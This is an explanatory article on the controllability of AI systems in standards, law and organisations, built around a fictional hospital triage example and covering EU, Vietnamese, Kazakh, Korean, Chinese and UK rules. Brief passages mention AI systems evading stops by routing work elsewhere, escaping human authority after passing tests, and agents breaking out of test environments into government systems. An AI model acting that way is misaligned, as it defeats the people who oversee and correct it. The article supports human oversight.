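# Controllability of AI systems in law and organisations, and its relation to safety and explainability

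## What it means for an AI system to be controllable

An AI system is controllable if people outside it can learn what state it is in and can change, override or end its operation in time. The idea comes from engineering, where control means watching a machine's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting the difference. Lawyers and managers use the word more broadly. When they ask whether a bank or a hospital has its AI system under control, they also want to know who is supposed to step in, whether that person is allowed to, and who answers for the result if nobody does.

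Controllability refers to both a property of the machine and an arrangement of people. Outsiders must be able to know the machine's state and to alter or end what it is doing, and someone must have the authority, information, time and duty to act. A seller can quickly demonstrate the technical property, but the arrangement of people exists only inside the buyer's organisation, where it must be in place at all hours.

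Researchers emphasise different aspects of control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that people must keep the leading role and the final say, however closely they work with AI systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) focuses on what a person needs to oversee a system effectively. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system and the situation to judge well, and causal power, meaning the ability to make a difference to what happens. Both depend on the system and on the employer. For example, a screen that displays the reasons for a result gives epistemic access only to someone with the training to read it.

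### A hospital buys a ranking system

In this fictional example, a hospital's emergency department sees 200 patients a day. The hospital buys a system that ranks waiting patients by urgency, using each new patient's complaint, age and vital signs. A software vendor built the system on a general-purpose model that another company trained and rents out. A nurse reviews the rankings. During the evening peak, a patient arrives every three minutes, and because the nurse also takes blood pressures and talks to relatives, she or he has about thirty seconds to review each ranking.

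The vendor is the provider, the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The nurse is the overseer, the person assigned to watch the system and intervene. The chain of responsibility is a record of who must do what and who answers for it, and it should run from the model's developer down to the nurse. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's output in a particular case, such as when the nurse moves a patient up the list against the ranking. When someone stops the system altogether, it should enter a fallback state, which the designers have chosen so that stopping does not itself cause harm. In the hospital, the last list stays on the screen with the time it was made, and the staff go back to their printed triage forms.

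Suppose the system mistakes a torn aorta for back pain, the nurse leaves its ranking unchanged, and the patient dies. Under fault liability, someone owes the family compensation only if they failed to take due care. Under strict liability, they can owe it even if they took due care. Whoever pays may then have recourse, the right to recover the money from another party in the chain. For example, the hospital might recover it from the vendor.

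Either half of controllability can be present in this department without the other. The vendor may supply a clear display, an override and a stop button, but if only the heads of department have the login for the override and they go home at six, nobody controls the system after that, even though it is technically controllable. Conversely, the hospital may give the nurse a written mandate and proper training, and add a second nurse at the peak. But if the software sends each ranking straight to the doctors' tablets and has no command for changing or halting it, the nurse can see a mistake but can't stop it from reaching the doctors.

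The missing command will probably be noticed sooner, because the nurse will complain about it in the first week. The missing login can go unnoticed for years, because the system has every item on the purchasing checklist. Even with both in place, a tired nurse may approve everything. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### The definition in the standards

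The formal definition of controllability comes from *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 22989 and published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their later document devoted to the subject, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, uses the same definition. It defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system", and a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent that performs a control".

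The word "external" in this definition means that an AI system never controls itself. ISO/IEC treat a controllable system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that does the controlling. Telling the ranking model in its own instructions to stop when in doubt would therefore not make it controllable. *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled "AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability", applies this idea to systems that act through software tools. A stop must halt the current task and block other routes to the same end, such as handing the job to another program; a verbal refusal is not enough. The stop must also be enforced while the system is running, because training can only encourage a model to comply.

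TS 8200 sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its states to the controller, and it must "accept and execute the control instructions from a controller", so that its state changes. A state is a stage of operation that shows in internal parameters or visible behaviour, such as ranking, waiting for data or being halted. For the nurse, this means being able to tell whether the list is live or froze ten minutes ago, and having a stop button that works. ISO/IEC class uncertain states as unsafe, so a frozen list that looks live is a fault even if no patient has yet been misplaced.

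The condition about states is harder to meet than it looks. ISO/IEC concede that nobody can determine the full range of a deep-learning model's outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. The hospital's system uses such a model. The vendor can give a complete list of states only for the software around the model (running, paused, failed), so a sensible buyer will take a promise of controllability to cover those states and ask separately about the model.

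The scope of TS 8200 has four areas. "State observability and state transition" covers the two conditions. "Control transfer process and cost" covers the handover between machine and person, which takes time and attention. "Reaction to uncertainty during control transfer" covers the period during the handover when the nurse may not know which rankings have already reached the doctors and the software may have no signal that the nurse has taken over. "Verification and validation approaches" covers ways to test whether the measures in the other three areas work.

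The list does not cover staffing. ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes the features that make control possible and deliberately leaves open who or what does the controlling, so a hospital that buys a system built to the specification still needs someone or something to control it. The specification also distinguishes controllability from "control" in risk management, which means an organisation's ability to restrict a source of risk. Policies and audits can be controls in that sense, so a vendor's brochure may list many controls without including a way to stop the system.

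### Three degrees of autonomy

Most real AI systems lie somewhere between controllable and uncontrollable. Article 17(2) of Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (17 November 2025) distinguishes three degrees of autonomy, according to how independently a system decides. With low autonomy, the system produces recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice. With medium autonomy, the system decides, but a person can still correct or cancel the decision. With high autonomy, correction or cancellation is "completely excluded or technically impossible" (unofficial English translation).

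The hospital's product could have any of the three degrees of autonomy. If the queue keeps its old order until the nurse confirms the new one, autonomy is low. If the new order takes effect at once and the nurse can move a patient back up, autonomy is medium. The version that sends rankings to the doctors' tablets with no command for changing them is highly autonomous. The model may be the same in all three cases. The degree of autonomy depends at least as much on how the vendor and hospital have connected the product as on how capable the model is.

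The scale is a coarse measure of controllability. It grades people's ability to correct single decisions, but a system whose decisions nobody can reverse may still have an off switch. It also ignores how much time people have to make each decision. A nurse who must confirm every ranking in thirty seconds nominally has the tightest control available, yet may catch fewer errors than a colleague who watches a medium-autonomy system and steps in twice a shift. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) favours the second kind of design. It argues that existing accounts of controllability give designers too little guidance, and it aims for systems in which people can step in without detailed monitoring or repeated corrections.

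Article 17 also contains a separate scale of risk, based on what would happen if a system broke down or stopped. The highest level covers systems whose disruption or termination could cause an emergency or endanger lives. Because the two scales are separate, a system can be easy to stop even though stopping it is dangerous, in which case a stop button is of little use without a fallback state.

Vendors and legislators do not mean the same thing by autonomy. In ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary, a system is autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goals without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system below that level is heteronomous, meaning that it operates under some outside constraint. The table of automation levels in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC report, classifies even a machine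 that completes its whole mission alone as heteronomous. A ranking system that nobody can correct, but that cannot change its own goals, is therefore highly autonomous under Kazakhstan's law but not autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition.

### Safety, explainability, oversight and self-reliance

Another vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), lists controllability, safety and transparency as separate characteristics of trustworthiness. People still conflate them, usually because they assume that a system with a human at the controls must be safe.

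Safety is a system's freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not anyone intervenes. The Bureau of Indian Standards document describes a self-driving car that is going slowly because there is black ice on the road. The driver, who does not know about the ice and cannot see why the car is going so slowly, takes over. The car is perfectly controllable, but taking over makes the journey more dangerous. Conversely, *Position* warns that a system may look harmless and robust in many benchmark tests and still escape human authority once something goes wrong in use.

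A system can be safe and still give wrong results. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and so blocks the loan. The system has failed at its task without entering an unsafe state. The applicant may consider the refusal harmful, but in functional safety, the engineering discipline behind these terms, harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. The distinction is less reassuring in an emergency department, where a wrong ranking itself delays treatment.

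Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a result, in a form they can use. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) ties it to "a given human audience", since a developer looking for a bug and a person applying for a loan need different explanations. A system can be explainable without being controllable. If the hospital's system printed a full and accurate account each morning of why each of the previous day's patients had their place in the queue, it would be highly explainable, but staff could not use the account to change what happened to those patients, who would already have left. A system can also be controlled without being explained, since a stop button works without any account of the model's reasoning. ISO/IEC consider controllability important for techniques that cannot provide full explainability. Explanations still matter for control, because knowing how to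 intervene is of limited use to someone who cannot tell when to do so, like the driver on the ice.

Human oversight is the assigned work of watching a system and intervening when needed. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) divides this work into observing, interpreting and interfering, and distinguishes it from human agency, which concerns the autonomy of the people a system affects (in the hospital, the patients). TS 8200 describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight", but a system can be controllable without human oversight. Suppose the hospital installs a small watchdog program that halts the ranking whenever the feed of vital signs breaks off, and gives the night nurse a halt button, but assigns nobody to watch the screen. The watchdog is an external agent, so it counts as a controller under the ISO/IEC definition, and the button makes the system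 controllable by people too. But the system has no human oversight until somebody is assigned to watch it and intervene when needed.

The last related concept shares only its name with controllability in the sense used here. In Chinese policy, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), translated as "independent controllability", means technological self-reliance: a country can develop and run a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft by legal scholars and not a statute, uses the phrase beside "independent innovation" in Article 18, on innovation in key technologies. The draft covers human intervention separately, in Article 9, which would require developers and providers to set up human supervision and audit mechanisms. A hospital in Chengdu that ran a Chinese model on Chinese chips could fully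 meet the aim of Article 18 even if its nurse had no means of stopping the ranking. If the hospital used a foreign model instead, it would fall short of that aim even if the nurse could override every line of the output.

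## Establishing how much control the law requires

To find out how much control the law requires over its ranking system, the hospital has to classify the use, identify its own role, list what a person must be able to do, and note what an authority may order. It has to follow this sequence because the classification determines which duties exist, and the hospital's role then determines which of them it has.

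The answers also depend on the country. The European Union, China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and South Korea all regulate human control of AI, and in all five the rules appeared, took effect or changed in 2026. The rules differ enough that the same arrangement of nurse, screen and stop button could satisfy one law and breach another.

### Classifying the use

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify through Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage (point 5(d)). Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system that is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the product needs an independent check before sale. Annex III explicitly covers the hospital's system, which may well be a medical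 device too, since software that informs treatment decisions often is.

The vendor may still argue for a lower class under Article 6(3), but the argument is weak. The article exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment, and the vendor can point to the nurse who reviews every ranking. The nurse has thirty seconds to check each ranking, though, so it will strongly influence who is seen first. The exemption also never covers profiling, which includes the automated evaluation of a person's health from personal data, and this is close to what the system does.

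In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the EU's AI Act, in part by narrowing the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the recitals exclude systems meant solely for convenience or "service efficiency". A vendor could not change the class of a triage system by calling it a queue optimiser, because the Annex III entry for triage does not depend on this definition. But the provider's description could decide the class of a product outside Annex III, such as software that schedules the servicing of ventilators.

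The date on which the high-risk rules start to apply also depends on how a system comes to be classed as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. According to Leaseurope, the federation of European leasing associations, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for the products in Annex I, and notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. A hospital whose system comes under both annexes should plan for the earlier date. It should also check how the rules treat a system bought before then, because the Act largely exempts systems already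 on the market until their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline for those meant for public authorities.

The European Union says the late preparation of technical standards is a main reason for the delay. Once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without one, the vendor has to argue from the wording of the Act that, for example, a stop button that takes ten seconds to work is good enough. Article 6(5) also requires the Commission to publish guidelines with examples of uses that are and are not high-risk. The hospital should keep on file the example closest to its own case.

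The other countries sort systems differently. Vietnam's law has three levels of risk, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the English text published by the government's news portal. The provider classifies the system before it goes into use and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. A high-risk system is one that can cause significant harm to life, health or other protected interests, which plainly includes triage. In Kazakhstan, the owner or possessor classifies the system. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses the term high-impact AI for systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including healthcare. A business must check whether its own system qualifies and may ask the science ministry to confirm.

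In April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued trial measures for the ethics review of AI projects. *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, lists controllability among the main subjects of review. Under the measures, a project's likely ethical risk determines whether it gets a general, simplified or emergency review, and the ministries are to publish a list of projects that need further examination by outside experts. The wording used here comes from the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a translation of the draft and, in a note on its *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says it is still translating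 the final version.

### Identifying the role

Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. However, under Article 25, a hospital that sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

Vietnam divides the roles more finely, into developers, providers, deployers and users. The hospital is a deployer, and the nurse, who works directly with the system, is a user. The hospital adopts the vendor's classification, but must work with the vendor to reclassify the product if the hospital modifies or integrates it in a way that creates new or higher risks. Connecting the rankings directly to the doctors' tablets, with no command for changing them, would require reclassification.

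Kazakhstan's Article 8 requires the "owner, possessor and/or user" to keep continuous control over a system at every stage of its life, to an extent that depends on their role. The law does not specify how much control each role requires. The hospital and the vendor must agree on this, preferably in the contract, or each may assume that the other is monitoring the system.

In South Korea, the hospital may have no duty of its own under the Act. The duties for high-impact AI fall on AI business operators, which are companies that develop AI or offer products or services using it. A hospital that only uses a vendor's tool in its own work may count as a user. The vendor would then have the duty of human supervision, even though the hospital employs the nurse.

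China's measures make the institution that conducts an AI project responsible for its ethics review, and require medical institutions, among others, to set up an ethics committee. The measures cover research, development and "other activities" that may pose ethical risks. A hospital that helps the vendor train or try out the system on its patients is probably conducting such a project. It is less clear whether buying a finished product counts, so the hospital should ask its committee before signing.

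### Listing what a person must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act lists the abilities a human overseer must have in more detail than any of these other laws does. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and paragraph 4 sets out the abilities in points (a) to (e). All five points carry the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much of each ability is enough.

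Under point (a), the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The nurse needs to know, for example, that the training data included few small children and that the model ranks them less reliably. Much of this knowledge has to come from the instructions that Article 13 requires the provider to supply. The nurse also needs a display that shows when the list has frozen.

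Under point (b), the overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is an odd requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it. A vendor might think an on-screen warning is enough to meet it, but a nurse who has read the warning two hundred times still has only thirty seconds for each ranking.

Point (c) requires that the overseer can interpret the output correctly. For example, a 3 beside a patient's name on the screen could mean third in the queue or the third level of urgency. On triage scales where level 1 is the most urgent, a nurse who mixes up the two could send the wrong patient through.

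Point (d) requires that the overseer be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the hospital, the nurse must be able to move a patient up the list, and the change must reach the doctors. The version that sends rankings straight to the tablets would fail this requirement, however good its explanations were.

Point (e) requires that the overseer can intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The button has to put the system into its fallback state, because the department would lose the queue if the screen went blank at the evening peak.

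Article 14(3) divides the measures that secure these abilities into those the provider must build into the system, where technically feasible, and those it must identify before the sale for the deployer to carry out. The Act allows either kind or both, provided they match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. In the example, the vendor would build the override, the stop button and the time stamp, and its instructions might call for two nurses at the peak, each with her or his own login. The hospital should check the instructions for omissions, because a vendor that wants its product to look cheap to run has no reason to recommend a second nurse.

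Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). For the hospital, competence means being able to triage the patient without the system, and training means instruction in this system and its known errors. Authority means that the nurse may override a ranking without telephoning the head of department. Support is the vaguest of the four, but it seems to require giving the nurse enough time. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the Act sets no staffing ratio.

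The Omnibus kept this duty, which appears in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. It softened a different duty, in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now they must take measures that support its development. A hospital could easily confuse the two duties. An introductory AI course for all staff may satisfy Article 4, but it does not train the nurse to oversee this ranking system. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

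Vietnam's requirement is broader and more briefly worded. Article 4(2) applies to "all decisions and actions" of AI systems, but the two English translations differ on what it requires. The VGP translation requires human oversight and "the capacity of human intervention", while Viet Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence* requires "human control and intervention". Under the first wording, it is enough that the nurse could change any ranking, while the second might require somebody to control every ranking. Article 14 supports the milder reading, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it and intervene, and the deployer to preserve that possibility during use.

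Two other provisions affect the nurse. Article 7(4) prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms of human control, so a manager who removed the override because it slowed the queue could be breaking the law. Article 14(3) requires users to follow operating procedures and to avoid unauthorised interventions that change a system's features. Moving one patient up the list is hardly such a change, but the hospital would do well to include the override in its procedures so that nurses don't hesitate to use it.

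Under China's Article 15(3), the review committee asks whether the system is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference, and whether plans exist for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. It also asks whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system. The word "basic" leaves open whether a stop button is enough or whether the nurse must be able to change individual rankings. Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI, along with risk management, explanation, user protection and record-keeping, but does not itself list what the supervisor must be able to do. Kazakhstan's Article 8 does not list these abilities either.

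| Law | What people must be able to do | Who must secure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, monitor and interpret the system, resist over-reliance, override outputs, stop it safely | Provider, through design and instructions; deployer, through qualified staff | From 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III; from 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| China, Article 15(3) | Control, guide and intervene in basic operation | The institution running the project, subject to ethics review | Before the project starts, then at follow-up reviews |
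| Vietnam, Articles 4(2) and 14 | Intervene in all decisions and actions | Provider, through design; deployer, during use | Since 1 March 2026 |
| Kazakhstan, Article 8 | Keep continuous control | Owner, possessor and user, according to role | Since January 2026, at all stages of the system's life |
| South Korea, Article 34 | Manage and supervise high-impact AI | AI business operators | Since 22 January 2026 |

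### Noting what an authority may order

The ranking can also stop without the nurse pressing the stop button. Suppose the patient with the torn aorta has died and the hospital suspects that the system misjudges other patients with the same complaint.

In the EU, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. The authority can then require corrective action, withdrawal or recall, and can restrict or prohibit the system if the company does not act. In Vietnam, the vendor must promptly repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. The hospital must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. The authority can also order a suspension. South Korea's science ministry can order a business to stop or correct a violation of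 the Act, and fine it up to 30 million won for ignoring the order. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

Kazakhstan's law has a similar but much narrower duty to suspend. Article 18 requires owners and possessors to take immediate measures, up to ending the system's operation, when they identify a risk of the circumstances in Article 17(3). Article 17(3) lists prohibited functions, such as manipulation, social scoring and unlawful processing of personal data. A ranking system that overlooks torn aortas has none of these functions, so the hospital would have to rely on the general duty to manage risks, which requires measures against known dangers but does not expressly require a halt. The law gives the responsible ministry supervisory functions but no express power to order a halt.

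In China, an institution's own ethics committee can stop a project. If the institution has no suitable committee, an outside service centre takes that role. The person in charge of the project applies to the committee or centre, and the application must include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Under the general procedure, at least five members attend the meeting, and the committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it. It can extend this period in complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, and a well-founded appeal gets a new decision within seven working days. After approval, the committee or centre reviews the project again, generally at least every 12 months, or every six for projects on the list for expert examination. It can suspend or terminate the project if the risks have changed.

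Geopolitechs compares this to the regulation of medicines. Both involve repeated checks, but a medicines regulator is not part of the company that makes the medicine, whereas this committee may belong to the hospital whose project it reviews. The measures require the hospital to ensure that the committee can work independently, and whether it does will depend on who appoints its members. Because the committee meets by appointment, it also cannot replace a button that stops the system immediately at any hour.

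### Control over every decision, or in proportion to risk

The EU bases the strength of required oversight on a system's risk, autonomy and context, while Vietnam's Article 4(2) applies, at least as a principle, to every decision of every AI system. For the hospital, this difference affects what the nurse has to pay attention to.

One argument for proportionate control is that reviewers have limited attention. Reviewing each of 200 patients once, for thirty seconds, would take a manageable 100 minutes a day. But each new arrival can change the position of everyone already waiting. With fifteen people in the waiting room and twenty arrivals an hour, the system could make up to 300 placements an hour, and a nurse required to approve each one would soon approve them all without reading them. A rule that lets the hospital concentrate review on, say, patients with chest or back pain and abnormal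 vital signs would probably catch more errors. Proportionate rules also avoid pointless review of systems that need little supervision, such as having a clerk confirm every decision of the hospital's spam filter.

The argument for covering every decision is that nobody knows beforehand which one will matter. If the system mistakes a torn aorta for back pain, the case looks routine, so a review that concentrates on alarming cases may miss it. A rule without exceptions is also easier to enforce, because providers gain nothing by describing their products as harmless. It also settles the conditions for highly autonomous systems, which Kazakhstan's law leaves to other statutes. Such systems are hard to defend under Vietnam's Article 4(2).

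Separating the power to change a decision from the duty to review it removes much of the conflict. The nurse should be able to change any ranking, because once the software has an override, making it work for every patient takes little extra work, and people get hurt in the exceptions. The duty to review rankings closely can vary with the risk. This approach is also the most workable reading of Vietnam's law, and it satisfies point (d) of the EU's list, which covers "any particular situation". It does not protect the patient whose case looks routine, so the hospital also needs to check routine rankings occasionally.

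### A public power to stop AI systems

The hospital can stop its own ranking system but not the general-purpose model underneath, which serves many other customers. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the state to be able to restrict or halt the deployment of such models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the absence of this power among ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

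The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and depends on the voluntary cooperation of developers. If the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer considers it safe, nothing guarantees that anyone will act. The committee therefore argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. It also argues on economic grounds that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that AI agents have damaged that trust by breaking out of test environments and gaining access to government systems.

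The committee's evidence also shows the limits of the proposal. Companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are difficult to control once released. A British order could stop a company from offering a model in the UK, but it could not recall a copy already running on a hospital's server. The power would be most useful before release and against companies that do business there.

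The government has come closer to the committee's diagnosis but has not adopted this remedy. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament before the report that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its cyber security bill to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. On that description, the clause is more relevant to the lack of statutory access to models, another of the committee's ten gaps, than to the power to halt them.

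Twelve days after the report, the Prime Minister proposed four international guardrails. The first is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The committee's chair told him that the principles echoed many of those in the report (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). But the Prime Minister's statement was not a formal reply, and it leaves open whether a government could order an intervention or would have to ask the developer to intervene.

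If the law grants this power, it will also affect hospitals that no regulator has visited. An order against the model's developer could stop the triage ranking in the middle of a shift, through no fault of the vendor or the hospital. Staff would then need the printed triage forms, as they would after a technical failure.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A hospital can work through all of this and still end up with too little control, most easily by classifying the use too low. In the EU, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and South Korea, a business or owner that saves money if the class is low makes the first judgement. The vendor's brochure may call the product "decision support" or a scheduling tool, and the purchasing department may copy that description into its file. The hospital may then omit controls that the correct class requires, including the qualified overseer and perhaps the override. It should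 classify the use by what happens in the department, not by the brochure's description. If a patient can wait longer because of the product's ranking, the product is doing triage. The hospital should also review the classification after every change to the software or the workflow, since a display that once only informed the nurse may now reorder the queue by itself.

The other mistake is to assume that naming a reviewer is enough to comply. Agent Liability EU, a website on the AI Act, describes Article 26(2) as requiring named persons with documented competence, authority and an escalation path. That is sensible advice, but the article requires actual competence and authority, which documents don't guarantee. For example, a hospital might name the night nurse as the reviewer and file a training certificate, while only the heads of department have the login for the override.

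The two mistakes can reinforce each other. A vendor that cites the nurse's review as the reason its system is not high-risk avoids the duties that would have made the review effective. The hospital can test whether the review has any effect by asking the nurse on shift to move a patient up the list and seeing whether the change appears on the doctors' tablets.

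## Assigning responsibility along the supply chain

The nurse named as reviewer checks the screen, but someone else may have been able to prevent the bad ranking. The mistake about the torn aorta may have begun with the model developer's training data, an instruction the vendor wrote for the model, a manager's decision to cut the second nurse from the evening shift, or the person at the desk who typed "back pain". The hospital should write down its chain of responsibility before the system goes live, because after a death every party has a reason to play down its own part.

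### Drawing up the chain

It is best to list the powers first and then assign each one an owner. The list should cover everything that can alter what happens to a patient: changing the model, changing the vendor's instructions to it, moving one patient, halting the ranking, restarting it, and deciding how many nurses work the evening peak. Hospitals that start from the organisation chart tend to assign responsibility to people who lack the system access to act on it.

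The hospital records what each party in the supply chain can change, what it can see, what it must do and whom it must tell. The entries below come partly from the AI Act and partly from terms a careful contract would add.

| Link | Can change | Can see | Must do | Must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, its safeguards, the date on which an old version retires | Its own test results, but no patients | Supply documentation and technical access; announce new versions in advance | The vendor |
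| Vendor | Instructions to the model, the screen, the override, the stop button, the model version in use | Its own tests; logs and complaints from hospitals that share them | Carry out the provider's duties; test each new version on triage cases | Hospital management; the authority after a serious incident; the developer about faults in the model |
| Hospital management | Staffing, logins, links to other software, whether the system runs at all | Incident reports, staffing figures, the contract | Assign able overseers and give them time; suspend a system that looks dangerous | The vendor and the authority; ward staff |
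| Ward lead | The rota, local procedures, the switch to paper forms | Override records, waiting times, nurses' complaints | Cover the peak; spot-check routine rankings | Hospital management |
| Nurse | One patient's place in the queue; the stop button | The patient, the ranking, the time stamp | Review and override; stop a frozen list | The ward lead; the doctors on shift |

The finished record should hold no one responsible for what they could neither foresee nor influence, and it should assign every important power to someone. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* allocates duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The vendor's benefit, its profit from the ranking,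 is a good reason to make it pay for damage, but unlike the other three criteria, it doesn't help decide who should stop the system.

In the torn aorta case, if the patient described a sudden tearing pain at the desk and the form had room only for "back pain", a nurse who saw only the form could not have foreseen the danger, so whoever designed the form should answer for the harm. If the patient said the same words to the nurse and the nurse did not change the ranking, the nurse should answer for the harm, having been able to foresee and prevent it.

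Often the party that can see a problem is not the one that can fix it. If the nurse notices that the system ranks toddlers too low, he or she can move each toddler up but can't retrain the model, so the nurse's duty is to report the pattern. The developer can retrain the model but doesn't see the patients, so its duty is to collect and read such reports. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, stresses that organisations using AI need a way to send problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. In the hospital, this could be as simple as a named contact at the vendor and a deadline for a reply.

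The choice of model version is the power most likely to have no owner. If the developer retires the old version and the vendor switches to the new one over a weekend, the department will have a different ranking system on Monday that looks the same. The vendor should test the new version on triage cases, and hospital management should be able to postpone the change until it has seen the results. A small vendor may be unable to promise this. Brown warns that some companies selling directly to customers lack the power or access to deal with every risk in what they sell. If the developer gives its customers no choice about updates, the vendor should say so before the hospital signs, and the hospital should plan to return to paper forms on the day of a switch it can't postpone.

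### When someone else becomes the provider

The table assumes that the vendor remains the provider, but under Article 25 of the AI Act another company or the hospital can take on that role, possibly without noticing. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on a system already on the market or in service. A regional distributor that relabels the ranking software therefore becomes its provider, as does a hospital group that rolls it out to its clinics under the group's brand. A contract can allocate the obligations differently.

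A party also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

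It is hard to tell when a change counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings, that is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off score through the vendor's own settings screen.

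The hospital can also change settings. Suppose the vendor had the system assessed for adults and the hospital switches it on for children. This looks like a clear case. Adjusting how much weight the ranking gives to blood pressure is less clear-cut, but it could still change who waits. The practical answer is for the vendor to list in its conformity assessment which settings a hospital may change and within what limits. CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice about how much the assessment covers. A broad assessment costs the vendor more at the start, while a narrow one leaves more of the reassessment to whoever changes the system later.

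CERRE also suggests that official guidance should cover changes to human oversight, because these can affect compliance as much as software changes. If the vendor's instructions require two nurses at the peak and the hospital removes one, the hospital should not assume that this is only a staffing decision. Because many small updates can add up, CERRE also suggests periodically checking whether the system is still the one that was assessed. The extra work seems worthwhile for a triage system.

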